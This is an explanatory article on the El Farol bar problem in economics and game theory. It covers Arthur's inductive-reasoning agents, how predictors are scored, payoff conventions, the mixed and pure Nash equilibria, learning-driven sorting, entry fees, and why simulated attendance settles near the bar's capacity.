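# The El Farol bar problem and adaptive agents that act only when a strategy has succeeded

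## What is the El Farol bar problem?

The El Farol bar problem is a puzzle in economics and game theory about people who must each decide, without consulting one another, whether to use something that is worth using only if not too many others do. The economist W. Brian Arthur set it out in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). In the standard version, a hundred people choose every week between going to a bar and staying home. The bar is pleasant if no more than sixty come and unpleasant if more do, and people know only the attendance figures from earlier weeks. Arthur wanted a small, exactly specified case for studying how people reason when they cannot work out what to do by logic alone. Other researchers have since used the problem to model road traffic, computer networks and financial markets. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, the economist Willemien Kets uses the bar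 to represent the wider question of how people divide a scarce resource.

El Farol is a real bar on Canyon Road in Santa Fe, New Mexico, where a musician named Gerry Carty played Irish music on Thursday nights in 1988. Arthur (2004), in *Foreword to The Minority Game*, recalled wondering each week whether it was worth going, and realising that others were wondering too. He programmed a simplified version of this problem in 1992 and presented it to the American Economic Association in January 1994. The economist assigned to discuss the paper objected that the problem already had a solution, since the bar-goers could toss coins. Arthur had thought of this and believed it missed the point. Physicists took to the problem more readily than economists did, and in 1997 two of them, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, conceived the minority game, a simplified model in which agents choose between two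 options and those who pick the less popular one win.

### The rules

Each week, N people decide whether to go to a bar with capacity L, and A is the number who attend. In the standard example, N = 100 and L = 60. Everyone chooses at the same time, without communicating beforehand. The population stays the same from week to week, everyone would like to go if there is room, and a bad evening does not make anyone less willing to go the next week. Afterwards everyone learns A, including those who stayed at home. This last assumption is generous because, as Whitehead (2008) remarked in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, people who stay home do not generally know what sort of evening they missed.

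Capacity here means the largest attendance at which the evening is still good, so the bar is uncrowded when A ≤ L and crowded when A > L. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) uses the same definition. Arthur called the evening enjoyable with "fewer than 60 percent" present, and had people go if they expected fewer than 60 and stay home if they expected more than 60, which leaves out an expectation of exactly 60. Whitehead counted 60 as crowded. The difference is only one person, but attendance in these models hovers around 60, so the convention needs to be specified.

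### Why a shared forecast fails

Arthur used the bar problem to challenge how economists handled expectations about the future. They often assumed that everybody forecasts with the same model, then looked for the model whose forecasts come true, on average, when everybody acts on them. They called the result rational expectations. The search for such a model fails in the bar problem. In Carroll's interview *W. Brian Arthur on Complexity Economics*, Arthur imagined an identical forecasting device on every desk in town. If it shows 74 for this Thursday, nobody goes, and if it shows 15, everybody does, so either forecast turns out wrong.

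No forecast that all hundred people trust can be correct. If it predicts an attendance of 60 or less, all of them go and attendance is 100. If it predicts more than 60, nobody goes. On his summary page, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur compared this to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if true and true if false.

Arthur concluded in 1994 that the problem has no deductively rational solution. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, accepted the argument about F but not this conclusion. The argument covers only a forecast that is a single definite number on which everyone acts alike. A forecast stated in probabilities can be known to everyone and still be right if people randomise, which is the coin-tossing answer Arthur heard in 1994. Zambrano's logic is correct, but it does not address Arthur's other reason.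 Many sensible forecasting models fit the same past attendances, and a person who does not know which ones the others are using has no well-defined way to pick one. Precedent is not much help either. Kets (2007), in *The Minority Game*, observed that people in such situations have to coordinate on being different from each other, which seems harder than coordinating on doing the same thing, because any shared expectation fails as soon as they act on it.

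Arthur proposed replacing deduction with induction. Deduction, in his sense, derives a conclusion by strict logic from well-defined premises. It breaks down in complicated situations partly because people's ability to reason is limited, and partly because they cannot count on others to reason perfectly and so have to guess at one another's guesses. He thought people in that position reason inductively. They look for patterns, form several working hypotheses, act on whichever seems most credible at the moment, and drop it once it has failed often enough. They keep a hypothesis because it has worked so far, not because they know it is correct. Arthur gave the example of a chess player who thinks an opponent is setting up a particular defence, plays on that assumption for a while, and revises it as the opponent makes more moves.

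### Predictors, strategies and scores

Arthur modeled this by giving each agent a set of predictors, which are rules that forecast next week's attendance from past attendance. In his invented example, the weekly attendance figures end in 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. The predictor "same as last week" then forecasts 35, "same as two weeks ago" forecasts 22, and "the mirror image around 50 of last week" forecasts 65.

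A strategy is a rule that turns past outcomes directly into an action. One example is "Stay home if both of the last two weeks were crowded, otherwise go." After attendances of 22 and 35, an agent using this strategy goes to the bar. Every predictor implies a strategy, since an agent goes when the forecast is at most 60 and stays home when it is higher. Many different predictors imply the same strategy, because forecasts such as 22 and 35 lead to the same action. Challet, Marsili and Ottino counted both kinds of rule in *Shedding light on El Farol*. If agents remember only last week's attendance, which can take 101 values, there are 101¹⁰¹ possible predictors (a number with 203 digits) but only 2¹⁰¹ strategies (31 digits).

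The score is the running record of how well a strategy would have done, and the agent updates it whether or not the strategy was in use that week. Modellers keep this record in two ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Arthur scored predictors by accuracy. Zambrano, working from Arthur's original code, gives the formula as

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × |forecast − A|,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old errors fade. The quantity is an average error, so the lowest score is the best. With λ = 0.75, a predictor with an average error of 12 that misses by 4 this week moves to 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. Challet and colleagues argued that a predictor should instead earn credit for the action it recommends. If 59 people come, a forecast of 5 was more useful than a forecast of 61, because it sent its holder to a bar that had room.

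An inductive agent holds several predictors or strategies and follows the one with the best score. Suppose an agent holds the three predictors in the table below, the mirror-image rule has the best score so far, and Arthur's series has just ended in 35. The agent stays home, and 58 people turn up.

| Predictor | Forecast | Implied action | Error when A = 58 | Was the action right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
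| Same as last week | 35 | go | 23 | yes |
| Mirror image around 50 of last week | 65 | stay home | 7 | no |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay home | 18 | no |

The mirror-image rule was the most accurate of the three that week, so scoring by accuracy gives the agent more reason to trust it. Scoring by action rewards only "same as last week", even though its prediction was furthest from the actual attendance. In Arthur's experiments, each of the hundred agents had a fixed set of predictors (6, 12 or 23, for example), drawn at random from a pool of several dozen types. Because their sets differ, agents can respond differently to the same history.

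Scoring strategies that an agent did not follow introduces a small error. Suppose exactly 60 people go and one agent stays home. The agent credits every strategy that recommended going, because 60 is within capacity. But if the agent had gone, attendance would have been 61 and the bar would have been too crowded. Kets described the same feature in the minority game, where players check whether a strategy would have picked the winning side but ignore how following it would have affected which side won.

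### What staying home pays

Arthur stated when a person would go to the bar, but not what anyone gains or loses by going. In the preprint of his 1994 paper, he says only, in parentheses, that utility need not differ much between attendance above and below 60. Later authors had to supply the payoffs, and did so in two incompatible ways.

In the version with fixed-payoff staying home, an evening at home is worth the same whatever the others do. Whitehead writes G for a good evening at the bar, B for a bad one and S for staying in, and requires only that G > S > B. Polenakis and colleagues set staying home at 0, an uncrowded visit at +U and a crowded one at −C, and Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, likewise uses zero for home. With symmetric payoffs, staying home is rewarded when the bar is crowded and penalised when it is not. Çetiner (2022), in *A Comparative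 Analysis of Different Expectation Models for the El Farol Bar*, lists examples of each kind. In some of the papers with symmetric payoffs every "correct decision" earns one point and every wrong one earns nothing, which comes to the same thing on a different scale. With gains and losses of one unit, the two versions look like this:

| | Uncrowded (A ≤ L) | Crowded (A > L) |
|---|---|---|
| Go (both versions) | +1 | −1 |
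| Stay home, fixed payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home, symmetric payoffs | −1 | +1 |

Under the fixed payoff, staying home is safe because an agent who never goes never loses anything. Under symmetric payoffs, staying home is a bet that the bar will be crowded, so an agent who always stays home loses every week the bar has room. Such a model has no safe choice unless its designer adds one, and abstaining later serves this purpose as a third option.

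The two versions can lead a person to the same decision. Someone who thinks the bar will be uncrowded with probability q expects 2q − 1 from going in either version. Staying home is worth 0 with the fixed payoff and an expected 1 − 2q with symmetric payoffs, so in both cases going is better when q is above one half. (If a person loses C on a bad evening at the bar and gains U on a good one, the threshold in the fixed-payoff version is C/(U + C). If the loss is three times the gain, going is better only when the person is more than three-quarters sure of finding room.) The totals for the whole population differ a great deal, however. If nobody goes, nobody loses anything under the fixed payoff, but all hundred people lose a point under symmetric payoffs, just as they do when everyone goes.

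Çetiner reports an argument that agents should also be rewarded for staying home on crowded nights, because "always go" is the best strategy if they score only by attending on uncrowded ones. This is true if a crowded evening is no worse than an evening at home. The argument doesn't apply to the fixed-payoff version in the table, where going every week is a poor policy if the bar is crowded more than half the time. Symmetric payoffs suit cases such as a trader who loses by being on the wrong side, whichever side that is. For an actual bar, the fixed payoff seems more natural, since few people who stay in on a Thursday are worse off because the bar is uncrowded.

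### Mean attendance, volatility and chance

Mean attendance and volatility summarise a run of the game. Mean attendance is the average of A over many weeks. Volatility, written σ², is the average of (A − L)², the squared deviation of attendance from capacity, as defined by Challet and colleagues. The mean alone doesn't show how far attendance is from capacity in a typical week. If a bar with a capacity of 60 alternates between 20 and 100 people, its mean attendance is 60, but it has forty empty places in every quiet week and is too crowded for anyone to enjoy in every busy one. Its volatility is 1,600, while a bar that draws 60 people every week has the same mean and a volatility of zero.

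Random choice provides a baseline for judging whether a given volatility is large or small. If each of the hundred people ignores the past and goes with probability 0.6, independently of the rest, expected attendance is 100 × 0.6 = 60. One person's attendance, counted as 1 or 0, has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variances of independent choices add up, so total attendance A has variance 24 and standard deviation √24, or about 4.9. Since the mean equals capacity, the volatility is also 24. Attendance falls between 55 and 65 in roughly three weeks out of four, and outside 50 to 70 in about three weeks in a hundred.

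These random bar-goers learn nothing from the past, yet their mean attendance equals the bar's capacity. They still find the bar crowded in about 46 percent of weeks, or 54 percent if exactly 60 counts as crowded, as in Whitehead's version. Agents who learn from the past do better than random choice only if their volatility, σ², is below 24. If it is above 24, they would do better to toss weighted coins. Populations of different sizes can be compared using σ²/N, which is 0.24 for random choice whenever capacity is 60 percent of the population. Arthur's agents did worse than random choice in the one long run that Zambrano reports from the original code. Over 10,000 weeks their mean attendance was 59.07, close to capacity, but the standard deviation was 12.8, which is a variance of about 164.

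## What does standard game theory predict?

The coin-tossing answer that Arthur heard in 1994 comes from standard game theory, which predicts that people will play a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The bar game has a great many equilibria even if people play it only once, and Arthur mentions one later in the same paper. His statement that there is "no deductively rational solution" therefore makes more sense as a claim about selecting an equilibrium than as a claim that none exists. Reasoning alone does not tell a person which equilibrium the others have in mind, or how a hundred strangers would reach it. Kets has a similar complaint about game theory in general. The usual argument for equilibrium is that someone could gain by acting differently whenever the group is out of equilibrium, but it doesn't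 follow that such changes lead the group into one.

### Exactly sixty goers

Suppose staying home is worth 0, an uncrowded evening at the bar is worth g, and a crowded one is worth −c, where g and c are positive. In a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, exactly 60 people go. Each of them gets g instead of the 0 they would get at home, while anyone at home who went would be the 61st visitor and get −c. No other attendance is stable, because with 59 or fewer at the bar a person at home could gain by going, and with 61 or more a visitor could gain by staying home. Any 60 of the 100 people can be the ones who go, so there are 100 choose 60 pure equilibria, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸.

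These equilibria are efficient. Bell points out that people who could predict one another perfectly would never overcrowd the bar, whereas in the standard public-goods problem even well-informed people overuse what they share. But the rules treat all hundred people alike, so even if everyone agreed that exactly sixty should go, nobody could work out whether they were one of the sixty.

### When everyone randomises

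There is one equilibrium that treats everyone the same, in which each person goes with the same probability p. People randomise only if going and staying home are equally good, since otherwise they would simply choose the better one. From one person's point of view, the number of the other 99 who turn up follows a binomial distribution, and there is room for one more if that number is 59 or less. Going is therefore worth

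g × P(Binomial(99, p) ≤ 59) − c × P(Binomial(99, p) ≥ 60).

Setting this equal to 0, the value of staying home, gives

P(Binomial(99, p) ≤ 59) = c/(g + c).

The left side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p rises, so only one value of p solves the equation. If g = c, the right side is one half and p is about 0.601. (Bell chose payoffs in which the loss is 2 percent larger than the gain, which brings p to 0.600.) Other ratios of cost to gain give these results:

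| c/g | Probability of going | Expected attendance | Chance that a visitor finds the bar crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.662 | 66.2 | 90% |
| 1/3 | 0.633 | 63.3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.601 | 60.1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.567 | 56.7 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.537 | 53.7 | 10% |

Expected attendance changes by only about twelve people across the table, but that is enough to change the bar from nearly always crowded for its visitors to rarely crowded.

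In every row, each person expects to gain 0 from going to the bar, the same as from staying home. Sixty people could have had a good evening every week, yet on average the hundred are no better off than if the bar were closed. If a crowded evening is only a little worse than staying home, people go so often that the bar is nearly always crowded. If it is much worse, people go less often and the bar usually has room, but the rare bad evenings cancel out the many good ones.

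Farago, Greenwald and Hall (2002), in *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, calculated how much the population loses this way. With g = c = 1, the total payoff of all hundred people peaks at 47.8 when p = 0.5, then falls to 18.8 at p = 0.58, roughly zero at 0.6 and −67.5 at 0.7. But p = 0.5 is not an equilibrium. If everyone else went half the time, a visitor would find room on about 98 percent of evenings, so each person would want to go every week, ignoring the harm to other visitors on evenings when one more person makes the bar too crowded.

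### Arthur's 40 percent

Arthur wrote that if the bar problem is a pure game of predicting, then forecasting above 60 with probability 0.4 and below 60 with probability 0.6 "is Nash". If people go when they forecast below 60, this means p = 0.6, which is almost exactly right when g = c. The equilibrium probability of forecasting a crowd is then 0.399. With symmetric payoffs, it is about 0.394. Arthur's claim fails when gains and losses are unequal. If the loss from a crowded evening is three times the gain from a good one, the equilibrium probability of forecasting a crowd is 0.433, and if the loss is a ninth of the gain, it is 0.338. Making the gains and losses small, as Arthur allows, doesn't change this, because p depends on the ratio of c to g and not on their size.

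Zambrano studied a more literal prediction game, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and loses a point for every unit between that number and the attendance that the others' forecasts produce. This game has no pure equilibrium. In all its mixed equilibria the median attendance is 60 and the mean is within one of that, so Arthur's proportions are again about right. However, players in equilibrium name only 60 or 61. (Zambrano says that only forecasts below 60 count as going, but the proof works only if a forecast of 60 does too.) Arthur's predictors produce numbers like 22 and 76, so agents who use them are not playing an equilibrium of this game, even in a week when 60 of them go.

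In *El Farol Revisited*, Böhm likewise finds that unbiased predictors exist once indifferent people randomise, and argues that boundedly rational predictors seemed necessary because the search had been in the wrong class. The existence of unbiased predictors doesn't explain why anyone would go with probability 0.601, because if the other 99 people do so, the remaining person gets the same expected payoff from going every week, never going or tossing a coin.

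### Why learners sort themselves

Experience may select an equilibrium where reasoning cannot. Whitehead studied this possibility using a reinforcement learning model that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth published in 1998. In effect, each person draws a ball from an urn each week, going to the bar if it is green and staying home if it is red. They put the ball back and add more of the same colour, in proportion to how good the evening was. Even a bad evening adds a few. Arthur's version generously assumes that people know the attendance on evenings when they stayed home, but this model does not require that. Whitehead proved that, with probability one, the population ends up in a pure equilibrium, divided into people who always go and people who almost never do.

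The proof relies on the bar being a potential game, which means that a single function changes by exactly as much as a person gains or loses by switching between the bar and home. This function equals gA when attendance A is at most 60, and 60g − c(A − 60) when it is higher. The 60th visitor raises it by g and the 61st lowers it by c, so it is highest at the pure equilibria. Learning increases the function on average. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises is a saddle point, so some small changes away from it raise the function's average value. For example, if one person starts to go slightly more often and another goes less often by the same amount, expected attendance stays the same but actual attendance varies less from week to week. This raises the average value, and further learning drives the two people's habits further apart.

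A population in which only some people have fixed habits shows why those habits reinforce themselves. Let g = c, and suppose that 50 people always go, 30 never go and 20 toss a fair coin. The coin-tossers find room on exactly half of their visits. The regulars find room 59 percent of the time, so they benefit from continuing to go, while the people who never go would find room only 41 percent of the time if they went. The odds differ because a regular is already part of the usual crowd and a newcomer would add to it. This arrangement is an equilibrium, of a type Whitehead calls asymmetric. Bell says that no asymmetric mixed equilibria exist, but her argument rules out only those in which two people randomise with different probabilities.

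Whitehead's theorem concerns the very long run. Bell simulated one learner of this kind among 29 people who each went to the bar with probability 0.61, with payoffs that made staying home the better choice. At first, the learner's probability of going rose from about 0.6 towards 0.8. It was still high after 50,000 rounds, or more than 900 years at one round a week. A theorem about where learning ends may therefore be of little help in predicting what people do over any realistic number of weeks.

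Simulations had pointed to sorting before Whitehead proved it. *Coordination in the El Farol Bar problem* (Chen and Gostoli, 2015) summarises one example, Reiner Franke's *Reinforcement learning in the El Farol model* (2003). In Franke's model, agents become more likely to go after a good evening and less likely after a crowded one, and the population tends to split into frequent visitors and people who very seldom go.

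Other learning rules can produce different outcomes. Farago and colleagues obtained complete sorting when each agent kept track of how often the bar had room on the evenings it went. When all agents relied on the same public record instead, attendance oscillated, because agents who share a forecast act alike and so make it wrong. They also tested no-regret learning, which makes an action more likely the better it would have done in the past. Mean attendance was 60.04, and they concluded that the agents had reached the equilibrium in which everyone randomises. However, they report a variance of 5.11, while random choice gives 24. If 5.11 is really a standard deviation, it fits their conclusion, since random choice gives 4.9. If it is a variance, attendance was much steadier than independent randomising would make it.

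### Efficiency against equality

Sorting fills the bar, but the benefit always goes to the same people. With g = 1, the population earns 60 points a week, all of which go to the same sixty people. When everyone randomises, each person has the same expected payoff, which is zero. Taking turns would be better than either. If the sixty changed from week to week so that everyone went three weeks in five, the bar would always be full and each person would average 0.6 points a week. Someone would have to draw up the rota, but nobody could then gain by breaking it, since each week's attendance would be a pure equilibrium.

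Chen and Gostoli, who call this outcome a "good society", tested whether a population could reach it unaided. Each of their hundred agents sees what four neighbours did the previous week and follows a table that lists an action for each of the 16 possible combinations. Agents whose recent decisions include a mistake may copy the table of a more successful neighbour or randomly change an entry in their own. They have much more information than Arthur's bar-goers. In every run, attendance eventually settled at exactly the bar's capacity. The most common result was still a split between those who always went and those who never did. All agents attended equally often in 18 percent of runs when they were arranged on a grid and in 2 percent when arranged in a ring. In some of the equal outcomes on the grid, each agent copied what one particular neighbour had done the week before, and the pattern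 of attendance moved across the grid one step a week.

Equal attendance became much more likely when Chen and Gostoli gave some agents on the grid a minimum attendance of 60 percent. These agents kept changing their tables until they reached it. With ten such agents out of a hundred, equal attendance was the most common outcome, and with twenty it was the only one. The rules do not force this result, because the twenty could all have been among sixty regulars, with the other forty staying at home. Chen and Gostoli describe these agents as averse to inequity, but the agents object only to their own low attendance.

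### A bar that sets prices

An entry fee can recover the value lost to crowding. In the game with g = c = 1, a fee of about 0.96 makes people indifferent between going and staying home when p = 0.5, the value at which the total payoff is highest. Patrons still expect to gain nothing, because the fee takes all the benefit of a less crowded bar, but it raises about 48 points a week. Sharing this money equally among all hundred people gives each of them almost half the value of a good evening.

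Farago and colleagues simulated a similar scheme in a version of the game where enjoyment changes gradually with attendance. A mayor charges visitors and divides the money among those who stay home. The mayor doesn't know what people want, so he raises or lowers the fee in small steps, reversing direction whenever the average payoff falls. In a population with three tastes for crowding, the fee and the average payoff both settled near their efficient value of 0.5. When all agents had the same tastes, the outcome was approximately efficient and fair, in that they were equally likely to attend.

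In June 2026 Polenakis and colleagues proposed a model in which the bar is a player that seeks profit. Each week it uses past attendance and revenue to choose a discount from a standard price. Patrons see the price, estimate who else is likely to come, and decide whether to go. A visitor's payoff is the enjoyment of the evening, which depends on attendance, minus the price. The bar's payoff is its revenue minus its costs, and it must avoid overcrowding, near-emptiness and bankruptcy. Both sides learn. Polenakis and colleagues describe the venue in earlier models as passive, although the mayor's fee in 2002 already adapted to people who were learning.

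People also have less information than in Arthur's problem, because those who stay home learn nothing about that evening. The paper says visitors see only a subset of the others present, but its formula gives that subset K − 1 members when attendance is K, which is everyone else in the bar. Polenakis and colleagues note that seeing only the evenings they attend could bias people's estimates, for instance if they tend to go when the bar is quieter.

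Payments from patrons to the bar cancel out of total welfare, which depends on how close attendance is to its best level. Variable prices could bring attendance closer to that level when patrons coordinate badly. Polenakis and colleagues warn that a bar with market power might also charge too much and keep attendance too low. This danger is less clear in their own model, where all patrons are alike. If those patrons have learned what to expect and are indifferent between going and staying home, the bar collects the entire benefit, so the price that maximises its profit also maximises total welfare. Overpricing becomes a problem when patrons value the evening differently or misjudge how crowded it will be.

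Polenakis and colleagues offer no simulation, proof or data to show how large any of these effects would be. They describe a possible cycle in which a discount draws a crowd, the crowd puts people off, and the bar, now empty, offers another discount. They leave open whether prices and habits would settle down instead.

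## Why does simulated attendance settle near the bar's capacity?

Each agent in Arthur's simulation follows whichever of its predictors has been most accurate. The agents are not given an equilibrium to follow, and nobody steers them with prices. Even so, Arthur reported that mean attendance "converges always to 60", the bar's capacity, and in 2026 Polenakis and colleagues described attendance as hovering near capacity, with significant fluctuations. Arthur thought that learning pulls attendance towards 60, but Challet and colleagues replied that the mean could be near 60 even if no agent learned. Other researchers' simulations have since produced averages several people away from capacity, and some runs in which the bar is crowded every week.

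### Two weeks in Arthur's simulation

Arthur gave each agent a random set of predictors. Those sets and some starting attendances fully determine the attendance in every later week. Each agent goes if its most accurate predictor forecasts fewer than 60, and it updates its predictors' scores once it learns the attendance.

Arthur's printed attendance series ends in 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22, 35. The table below applies his seven example predictors to it, and two of the forecasts differ from his. He gave 49 as the average of the last four weeks, but the last four average 38, and 49 is the average of the last eight. He also gave 29 for the eight-week trend, but a least-squares line gives 27. Neither correction changes whether an agent would go.

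Suppose the predictors in use are spread evenly over the seven types. Four of the seven types lead their users to go, so 57 people come.

| Predictor | Forecast | Action | Error when 57 come | Forecast for the following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | go | 22 | 57 |
| Mirror image around 50 of last week | 65 | stay home | 8 | 43 |
| Always 67 | 67 | stay home | 10 | 67 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 38 | go | 19 | 43 |
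| Trend over the last eight weeks | 27 | go | 30 | 44 |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | go | 35 | 35 |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay home | 19 | 40 |

For the following week, every forecast except "always 67" is below 60. If the agents were still spread evenly across the forecasts, 86 of them would go. The low forecasts would miss by 29 to 51 and "always 67" by only 19, so agents with "always 67" among their forecasts would have a reason to switch to it and stay home.

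In Arthur's experiments, regular cycles did not last. If several people expect a crowd because there was one three weeks ago, they stay home and break the pattern. On average, 60 percent of the predictors in use forecast below 60 and 40 percent forecast above it, but agents kept changing which ones they used. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. He found the same results with different types and numbers of predictors. Zambrano noted that this split is equivalent to the mean attendance of 60, because an agent goes exactly when its predictor forecasts fewer than 60.

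Zambrano's run of 10,000 weeks with the original code also casts some doubt on the claim about cycles. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, whereas a random order would produce about 5,000 crossings. Crowded and quiet weeks therefore tended to alternate. A person who went after every crowded week and stayed home after every quiet one would have chosen correctly about four times in five. Arthur's agents removed regular cycles but left this rough alternation in place throughout the run.

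### The pull towards 60

Arthur argues that feedback keeps attendance near capacity. Suppose 70 percent of the predictors in use forecast above 60 for a long time. Only about 30 people come each week, so predictors that forecast around 30 gain credit and those that forecast above 60 lose it. Agents switch predictors, and attendance rises. Arthur says this works even if many predictors tend to forecast high, as long as the pool covers the range of possible attendances to some degree. If every predictor could only forecast below 60, all hundred people would come every week, because no agent could switch to a predictor that forecast above 60.

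This argument shows which way attendance is pulled but not where it settles, and Arthur acknowledged that making it exact would be difficult. Zambrano filled part of this gap. Arthur's code scores predictors by absolute error, and the single forecast with the smallest average absolute error is the median. If attendance were 60 or less in more than half of all weeks, a forecast of 60 would have a smaller average error than any higher one. Agents free to choose their forecasts would stop predicting more than 60, and everybody would go, which contradicts the assumption that the bar is usually uncrowded. The same reasoning rules out a bar that is crowded more than half the time. This fixes the median but lets the mean differ somewhat. In the long run of Arthur's code, the median was exactly 60 and the mean was 59.07.

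Zambrano goes further and concludes that the whole long-run distribution of attendance converges to the equilibria of the prediction game. This theorem explains the centre of the distribution better than its spread. People randomise independently in those equilibria, which keeps the standard deviation below 5, but the run's was 12.8. One likely reason for the gap is that the proof lets agents choose freely among forecasts. Arthur's agents each have only a handful of predictors, all fed the same history, so many agents change their minds in the same week.

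### Would the mean be 60 without learning?

Challet and colleagues argued that Arthur's main result needs no intelligence at all. A predictor assigns a forecast between 0 and 100 to every possible attendance history. Suppose that an agent draws one at random from all the predictors that could exist. For any given history, each of the 101 forecasts is then equally likely, and 60 of them (0 to 59) are below capacity. The agent therefore goes with probability L/(N + 1) = 60/101, or 0.594, and a hundred such agents have an expected attendance of 59.4. (If a forecast of exactly 60 also means going, the figure is 60.4.)

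Most predictors recommend going after about 60 percent of histories. With a memory of one week there are 101 possible histories. A strategy that recommends going after K of them corresponds to 60ᴷ × 41¹⁰¹⁻ᴷ predictors, since 60 of the possible forecasts are below capacity and 41 are not. (The paper's formula swaps the two bases, but its conclusion is right.) "Always go" therefore has far more predictors than "never go", but each is a single strategy, and a great many strategies lie between them. More than 95 percent of all predictors recommend going after between 50 and 70 of the 101 histories. With a memory of two weeks there are 10,201 histories, and almost every predictor recommends going after 58 to 61 percent of them.

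An agent who picks one of these predictors and never checks its record will go about 59 percent of the time, so mean attendance is close to 60 before anyone has learned anything. But no sensible person forecasts this way, since a predictor drawn at random might forecast 12 after an attendance of 60 and 95 after an attendance of 61. Challet and colleagues acknowledge that predictors should be consistent with past observations and should not change their advice over a trivial difference. They expect, but do not prove, that any reasonable set of predictors would give the same result, especially an unbiased one. Arthur had made the stronger claim that attendance would average 60 even if the predictors were biased in one direction.

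Challet and colleagues tested a version of that claim. Their agents remember only whether each of the last m weeks was crowded, and each agent holds a few strategies that, on average, recommend attending in response to half of the possible patterns. Capacity is 60 and the number of agents varies. Without learning, half of the agents would go, so mean attendance would equal capacity only in a population of 120. Their theory, which replaces the real history with random patterns, implies that learning brings the mean to capacity for any population between roughly 95 and 160 when each agent has two strategies and a two-week memory. With a three-week memory the range narrows to about 105 to 145, and with a six-week memory it disappears. Arthur's 100 agents would fall within the two-week range, so learning would raise their mean attendance from 50 to 60.

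Attendance can vary over a range because many agents hold strategies that disagree. Suppose a hundred agents hold two strategies each. After any pattern, about 25 of them have two strategies that recommend going, 25 have two that recommend staying home, and 50 have one of each. Attendance could then be anything from 25 to 75, depending on which strategies the 50 are following. But an agent follows the same strategy after every pattern until the scores change. Two weeks of history produce only four patterns, and a hundred agents can adjust to all of them. Six weeks produce 64, which is too many for a hundred agents. So learning corrects the mean, within limits, when the strategies are biased. Challet and colleagues thought it was harder to explain the size of the fluctuations around capacity, which the next section covers.

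### Accurate forecasts and good advice

Where attendance settles also depends on whether agents score their predictors by accuracy or by whether their forecasts give good advice. A forecast of 61 when 59 people come is accurate but gives bad advice. The notes to NetLogo's *El Farol Extensions*, a teaching version of the simulation, explain that Arthur's agents try to predict attendance well, which is different from trying to go when the bar is uncrowded.

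A predictor that forecasts attendance more accurately can give worse advice indefinitely. If attendance alternates between 50 and 70, a predictor that always forecasts 59 misses by 10 on average, and its advice, always to go, is right half the time. Another predictor forecasts 100 after a quiet week and 0 after a crowded one. It misses by 40 on average, but its advice is right every week. An agent that scores predictors by accuracy will prefer the constant forecast and never learn that the other gives better advice. This may be why the alternation in Arthur's code persisted.

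Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar Problem*, compared the two kinds of scoring. Each agent holds s predictors, and each predictor is a weighted sum of the last m attendances, with fixed weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. In one version, agents follow the predictor that gave the most correct advice over the last m weeks, and in the other they follow the one with the smallest squared errors. Cohen and Restrepo looked for fixed points, which are levels of attendance that repeat every week once reached.

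Suppose the bar's capacity is 60 percent of the population, each agent has two predictors and a memory of two weeks, and 70 percent have been coming every week. Under advice scoring, any predictor that now forecasts a crowd has a perfect record, so an agent who holds one follows it and stays home. Only agents whose predictors both forecast below 60 will go. After a run of 70s, a random predictor forecasts below 60 with probability 0.84, and the probability that both do is 0.84², or about 0.70. So 70 percent go again, and the bar is crowded every week. The people inside would prefer to be at home, but neither of their predictors forecasts a crowd. By the same equation, a third predictor lowers this fixed point to about 64 percent, and with a fourth it no longer exists. Attendance then moves above and below capacity, often in large swings. It cannot get stuck below capacity in this version,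 because after a run of quiet weeks an agent needs only one predictor that recommends going.

When agents score predictors by accuracy, attendance can get stuck above or below capacity. If attendance is constant, agents follow the predictor whose forecast is closest to it, even if that forecast is on the wrong side of capacity. For example, if capacity is 60 and attendance is 71, a forecast of 59 beats a forecast of 90, so an agent with those two forecasts goes to a crowded bar. With two predictors and a two-week memory, Cohen and Restrepo's equation gives a fixed point at about 71 percent when capacity is 60 percent. When capacity is 90 percent, the fixed point is about 83 percent, and the bar has empty places every week. Giving agents many more predictors does not solve the problem, because they all find nearly the same best forecast and act on it together. Attendance can then jump between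 nobody and everybody.

These fixed points depend on an unusual set of predictors. The random weights average zero, so after a steady run of attendances half of the predictors forecast a negative number. Challet and colleagues had already suggested that the weights should add up to 1, to avoid systematic error. If they did, every predictor would forecast 70 after a run of 70s, so everybody would stay home and attendance could not remain at 70. The example still exposes a gap in Arthur's feedback argument, because he assumes that agents whose predictors fail have better ones to switch to. Cohen and Restrepo let agents who were often wrong draw a new set of predictors, with a new size and memory length. Attendance then crossed capacity in cases where it had been stuck, and it generally stayed closer to capacity.

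### Agents that invent new predictors

Arthur anticipated the objection that his agents had only "fixed sets of clunky predictive models", but wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent agents changed the results qualitatively. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999) tested this in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* with a hundred agents, each of which had ten predictors that weighted up to ten past attendances. Before every decision, an agent made a slightly altered copy of each predictor, tested all twenty on the last 12 weeks, and kept the ten with the smallest squared errors. It repeated this ten times and then acted on the best predictor.

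Fogel and colleagues ran 300 trials of 982 weeks each. After the first hundred weeks, mean attendance was 56.3, and none of the trials settled around 60. In a typical trial the standard deviation was 17.6. They concluded that Arthur's stable average came from using fixed, deterministic rules, and that the mean did not usefully describe such a variable system. Their results differ less from Arthur's than this suggests, because attendance in his model also kept fluctuating. The long run of his code had a mean only about three people higher, and a standard deviation of 12.8.

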